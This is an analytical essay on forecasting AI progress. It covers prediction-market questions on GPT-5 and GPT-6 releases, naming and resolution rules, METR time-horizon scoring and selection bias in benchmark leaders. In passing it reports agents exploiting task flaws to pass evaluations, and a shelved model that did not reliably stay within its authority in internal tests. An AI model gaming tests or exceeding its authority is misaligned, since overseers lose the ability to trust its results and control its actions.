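As early as June 2021, Matthew Barnett posted a question of this kind on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and are scored for accuracy. The 37 forecasters who answered *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* (Barnett, 2021) settled on a median of 21 August 2022, nearly seven months too early. Metaculus resolved the question as "ambiguous" on 1 January 2023, presumably because OpenAI still hadn't announced GPT-4. The company announced it ten weeks later.

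Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) opened on 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, and drew 1,229 forecasters. Their final median was 14 August 2025, only a week after the actual announcement, but they made that forecast just before the event, when the launch was plainly close. The middle half of the predictions covered only six weeks, from 30 July to 12 September.

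Earlier forecasts were less accurate. In September 2024, traders on Manifold, a site where people trade predictions with play money, gave a 62% chance that GPT-5 would be out before March 2025, in the market *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?* The model came out five months after that deadline. In the meantime, OpenAI released o1, o3 and GPT-4.1, which improved on GPT-4 but did not count as GPT-5 in this market.

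The people who wrote these questions knew that a name might change, and tried to allow for it:

| Question | What would count | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in 2023, from the RAND Forecasting Initiative | A successor to GPT-4 under any name, open to the public | An "update (e.g., GPT-4.5)" |
| GPT-5's broad release, on Manifold | A model under another name, if OpenAI made clear it was the one people expected to be GPT-5 | A test release, or another name without such a statement |
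| OpenAI's next major model and SWE-bench, on Manifold | A model called GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, or trained with over 10^26 FLOP, or chosen as GPT-4's successor in a poll | A better model that met none of these conditions |
| Claude 3.5 Opus against GPT-5, on Manifold | Claude 3.5 Opus only | Its successors, including Claude Opus 4 |

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* ended with a forecast of 2%, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 in 2023. But it did add function calling, a browser and a code interpreter to GPT-4 that year, and a policymaker who read the 2% as a sign that little would change would have missed these changes.

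*Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) achieve over 50% resolution rate…* gives three ways for a model to qualify, and they can conflict. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the question's compute threshold, so GPT-5 would qualify by name but not by compute. xAI's Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would easily pass the threshold, yet it scores 147.1 on the index, below GPT-5. Compute is a less arbitrary criterion than a name, but the model trained with more compute isn't always the more capable one.

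The last question in the table, *Will Claude 3.5 Opus have a higher Chat Arena Elo than GPT-5?*, depended on a model that Anthropic never released. Its next Opus was Claude Opus 4. When a trader asked whether that model counted, the answer was "Sadly it does not", and the market was on course to be cancelled. Traders may have had good reasons for their views on whether Anthropic or OpenAI would be ahead, but the question could no longer be used to test those views.

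Forecasts for GPT-6 had the opposite problem, because a model with that name arrived earlier than expected. In October 2025, the 16 forecasters on another Metaculus question, *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (exmateriae, 2025), had a median of 9 March 2027. *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (Metaculus, 2025) displayed a range for that question of 26 September 2026 to 15 December 2027. A later reading, listed beside H559's GPT-5 question, put the median at 27 May 2027. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, before the lower end of the range in either reading.

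This was not a terrible miss. If Metaculus displayed the middle half of the forecast, as it did for GPT-5, its forecasters had given a date before 26 September about a one-in-four chance. It isn't clear what they got wrong. A forecaster who correctly expected the index to reach 167 by September 2026 could still have missed the date by assuming OpenAI would call the model GPT-5.7.

### Two prices for one model

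In August 2026, traders had an unusual chance to bet on a model and its name separately. On 1 August, OpenAI had described results from "Astra", its "next major model", without giving it a number. Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) would pay out if OpenAI released that model under any name, as long as OpenAI or credible reports confirmed it was the same one. The name GPT-6 alone would not be enough for a model to count.

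In mid-August Polymarket's traders gave Astra a 40% chance of release by 15 September and a 78% chance by the end of that month. A week earlier OpenAI had said it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability, which made the date harder to predict. Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?* lists a price of 21% for "GPT-6" by 15 September. The gap between that price and Astra's 40% is suggestive at best, because people had traded only $10.64 in the GPT-6 market and its buying and selling prices were 20 cents apart.

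The prices on Kalshi, another prediction exchange, provide a cleaner comparison. Hari (2026), in *GPT-6 Release Date Odds*, reports that on 2 September "Astra" before 1 October traded at 98 to 99 cents, and "a model called GPT-6 or greater" before the same date at 87 to 89. If Astra was the only model that could have won the second bet, the chance that OpenAI would call it GPT-6, given a release by then, was about

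0.88 / 0.985 ≈ 89%.

The traders were almost certain that the model was coming, but they still put the chance that OpenAI would not call it GPT-6 at about one in nine. OpenAI launched it the next day as GPT-6 Astra. The name settled the second bet but had no effect on the model's abilities.

Even "release" needs a definition. Polymarket's rules did not count private access. OpenAI first gave Astra to selected organisations and planned to extend it to ChatGPT subscribers over the following days. If a Polymarket deadline had fallen in those days, traders could have disagreed about whether the model had been released.

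Polymarket later asked when OpenAI would release "Astra 6.1 or higher", with prices of 29% for the end of October and 74% for the end of December. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which counted only because the question included "or higher". The rules excluded new snapshots of GPT-6 Astra, so the market would not have counted the same improvements if OpenAI had released them in a snapshot under the existing name, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

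### Questions about what a model can do

Forecasters can avoid most of these problems by asking when a system will reach a given level of performance. In June 2023 Metaculus' *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves on GPT-4's factual accuracy?* (2023) did this, although it still named the company and the baseline. It resolved on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o, while the GPT-5 question stayed open for another 15 months. An incremental release had met the standard sooner than the 49 forecasters expected. Their median date was 16 November 2024, and they put three-quarters of the probability on dates after 7 July 2024.

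A question can also define the event by a model's lead over other models. In *By what date will OpenAI release a model…*, from the forecasting company FutureSearch, a model must lead on most major benchmarks for at least four weeks to count as a "step change". FutureSearch thinks no current OpenAI model qualifies, since GPT-6 Astra has trailed Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. But a lead depends on the competition as well as the model. If three companies all made large advances in the same month, it might be that none of them qualified. A modest improvement could qualify in a year when competitors made little progress.

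The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has asked what the best 80% time horizon will be by the end of 2026, without naming a company or model. The 80% horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. On the simplified curve that METR's measure uses, with β set to 1, it is a quarter of the usual 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours. The stricter standard keeps the answer within the range of METR's tasks for longer. METR considers 50% horizons measured above 16 hours unreliable with its current task set.

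If METR tested a retrained checkpoint, it would count towards this question as much as a new generation, but the answer depends on how METR scores its tests.

### When the scoring matters more than the upgrade

In June 2026, METR published three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. The figures differ because METR scored the model's attempts in different ways, and METR didn't regard them as robust. Evaluators running any test of this kind face a difficult choice when an agent gets the right result by exploiting a flaw in the task. They can count the attempt as a failure, count it as a success or exclude it.

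The highest of METR's figures is about 24 times the lowest. That is roughly the whole gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which Epoch AI put at a factor of 25, or about 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months. The October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its horizon by a factor of only 1.5. A forecaster who compared one model's lowest figure with the next model's highest could mistake a small update for a major advance.

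The figures spread so widely because the curve becomes very sensitive once a model succeeds on most of the long tasks. With β at 1, the horizon is

*h* = *t* × *p* / (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the success rate on tasks of length *t*. Success on 41% of 16-hour tasks gives a horizon of about 11 hours. At 82% the horizon is about 73 hours, and at 94% about 250. Going from 82% to 94% means 12 more successes in every hundred attempts, which a handful of disputed runs could supply if a test has few tasks that long.

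On the same simplified curve, METR's three figures give 80% horizons of about 3, 18 and over 68 hours. The choice among them could affect the answer to the Forecasting Research Institute's question more than any model released in late 2026. Forecasters need to know the scoring rule before choosing a number, and whoever settles the question should apply the rule that was in force when it opened.

Averages of many benchmarks can also shift. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index similar to Epoch AI's index. On launch day GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on it, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points below Claude Fable 5.1 (Willison, 2026). A day later Artificial Analysis (2026) published a revised index with more private test material and corrected answer keys, on which Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 4 points. By 9 September Artificial Analysis reported that Astra's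 lead was 6 points and that it was level with Fable 5.1.

In under a week, the measured gain from a new generation went from zero to 6 points. The revisions may well have been improvements, since private questions are harder for companies to train on. But the outcome of a bet on the size of the gain would have depended on the day it was settled.

### Why the best score tends to be too high

Trend lines usually follow the best score so far, and frequent releases make that score misleading in a particular way. Suppose ten models are equally capable, and each receives a score with some random error. The model with the luckiest error comes first, so the top score overstates what any of them can do. The expected size of the overstatement depends on the number of models:

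| Equally capable models | Expected excess of the top score, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

If the error on an index like Epoch AI's had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the top scorer among ten equally capable models would appear, on average, 2.3 points better than it was, which is more than GPT-5's lead over o3-pro. The real error is hard to give as one number because some of it shifts every model's score in the same direction. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5 runs from 147.3 to 156.3.

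The bias distorts a long trend less than it distorts a single record. If the number of close competitors stayed at ten, every record would be about 2.3 points too high, but the slope would be right. If that number grew from two to twenty in two years, the bias would grow by about 2 points. Real progress at 15 points a year would be 30 points, so the trend would be roughly 7% too steep. That error is tolerable over two years, but a 2-point error is too large over two months, when real progress would be only 2.5 points.

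The order at the top is even less certain. In June 2026 ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the record from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. In Epoch AI's current table, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.29 and Fable 5 has 161.00, so Fable 5 no longer counts as having set a record. The scores can change even if the models don't, because Epoch AI fits all its results together, and new data on one model or benchmark can shift the others by a point.

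Testing the leader again would reduce the bias, because good luck is unlikely to repeat. A tester could also use half the benchmarks to choose the leader and the other half to measure it. Luck affects a trend through the average of the top five models less than a trend through the top model alone, although the average describes something slightly different.

### Release dates and models that stay inside

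Two other errors tend to make progress look slower than it is. The first is in how models are dated. Epoch AI lists o3 as published on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced its results, and as released on 16 April 2025. At 15 points a year, the index would rise by almost 5 points in those four months, which is more than it rose in most of the steps from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro.

A delay between finishing a model and releasing it shifts the trend line to the right, and if the delay grows, it also flattens the line. If companies once released models one month after finishing them, and two years later took four months, the public would see 21 months of progress in those 24 months. Safety reviews could lengthen the delay, as OpenAI's testing of Astra's hacking abilities did, and so could a shortage of computers to serve customers.

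The second error comes from models that never reach the public. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, because the model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests. OpenAI shelved it because of its behaviour, so the decision is weak evidence of how capable it was. It may have been the best model in existence for some weeks, but a trend based on public releases leaves it out.

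OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the November release with GPT-6 Astra, not the shelved GPT-6.1. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run. It also gained 9 points on a test of scientific work and 6.2 on OpenAI's own test of long office projects. Part of each gain may date from GPT-6.1, but a trend based on public models would show no improvement in the Astra line for eleven weeks and then all of it on one day.

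Epoch AI's table has a similar gap. It lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased and without an index score.

These errors don't reliably cancel out. Luck inflates the top score by a couple of points whatever the company does, while the effect of a withheld model depends on how good it is and how long the company withholds it. Released models are the right ones to count when forecasting what the public will be able to use, but they give only a lower bound on what the companies themselves can do, including how much AI speeds up their research.

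### The case for counting generations

Some forecasters may still reasonably prefer to count generations. A company can fine-tune a model every few hours but rarely repeats the large pre-training run. A new run may raise the limit on what later fine-tuning can achieve, so it is a natural point to expect surprises and test thoroughly. The European guidelines also define a model by its pre-training run. A list of generations is short enough to remember easily.

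GPT-6 Astra offers some support. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, it scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-6.2 Astra then scored less than 8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was also the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model "a new generation of intelligence" and credits years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

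Other tests show no such break. On OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That 6.9-point gain is about as large as GPT-6.2 Astra's later gains on OpenAI's office and science tests, though points on different benchmarks aren't equivalent. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75, an improvement the score doesn't reflect.

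A cheaper model can also overtake the previous flagship without a new major version number. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol, its everyday model, beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of everyday tasks at about one-seventh the cost. A forecaster who treated "GPT-6" as one level of capability would have had to choose among several models within three months.

The argument from pre-training also holds only if a new name means a new pre-training run, which outsiders usually can't confirm. As Amodei pointed out, a company may replace an old model with a newly pre-trained one of the same size. It may also keep training the old model and give the result a new number. Outsiders can't tell from GPT-5.5's version number or its 8.6-point gain whether OpenAI built it on a new base model or on GPT-5's, since further training could produce a small or a large gain.

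A later knowledge cutoff doesn't prove that a model came from a new pre-training run, because a developer can add recent text to an old model without repeating the whole run. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 2026 as Astra's cutoff, so OpenAI must have trained it on some recent material. But OpenAI also moved GPT-4o's cutoff forward without changing the model's name.

Pre-training runs are therefore worth tracking, but model names are a poor way to track them. A developer could publish the start date and compute of the run behind each model, along with the number of later checkpoints. Forecasters could then check whether capability jumps after a new run or continues along the trend. They currently have little data for this. Epoch AI's table gives only a speculative compute estimate for GPT-5, and none for OpenAI's releases from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.
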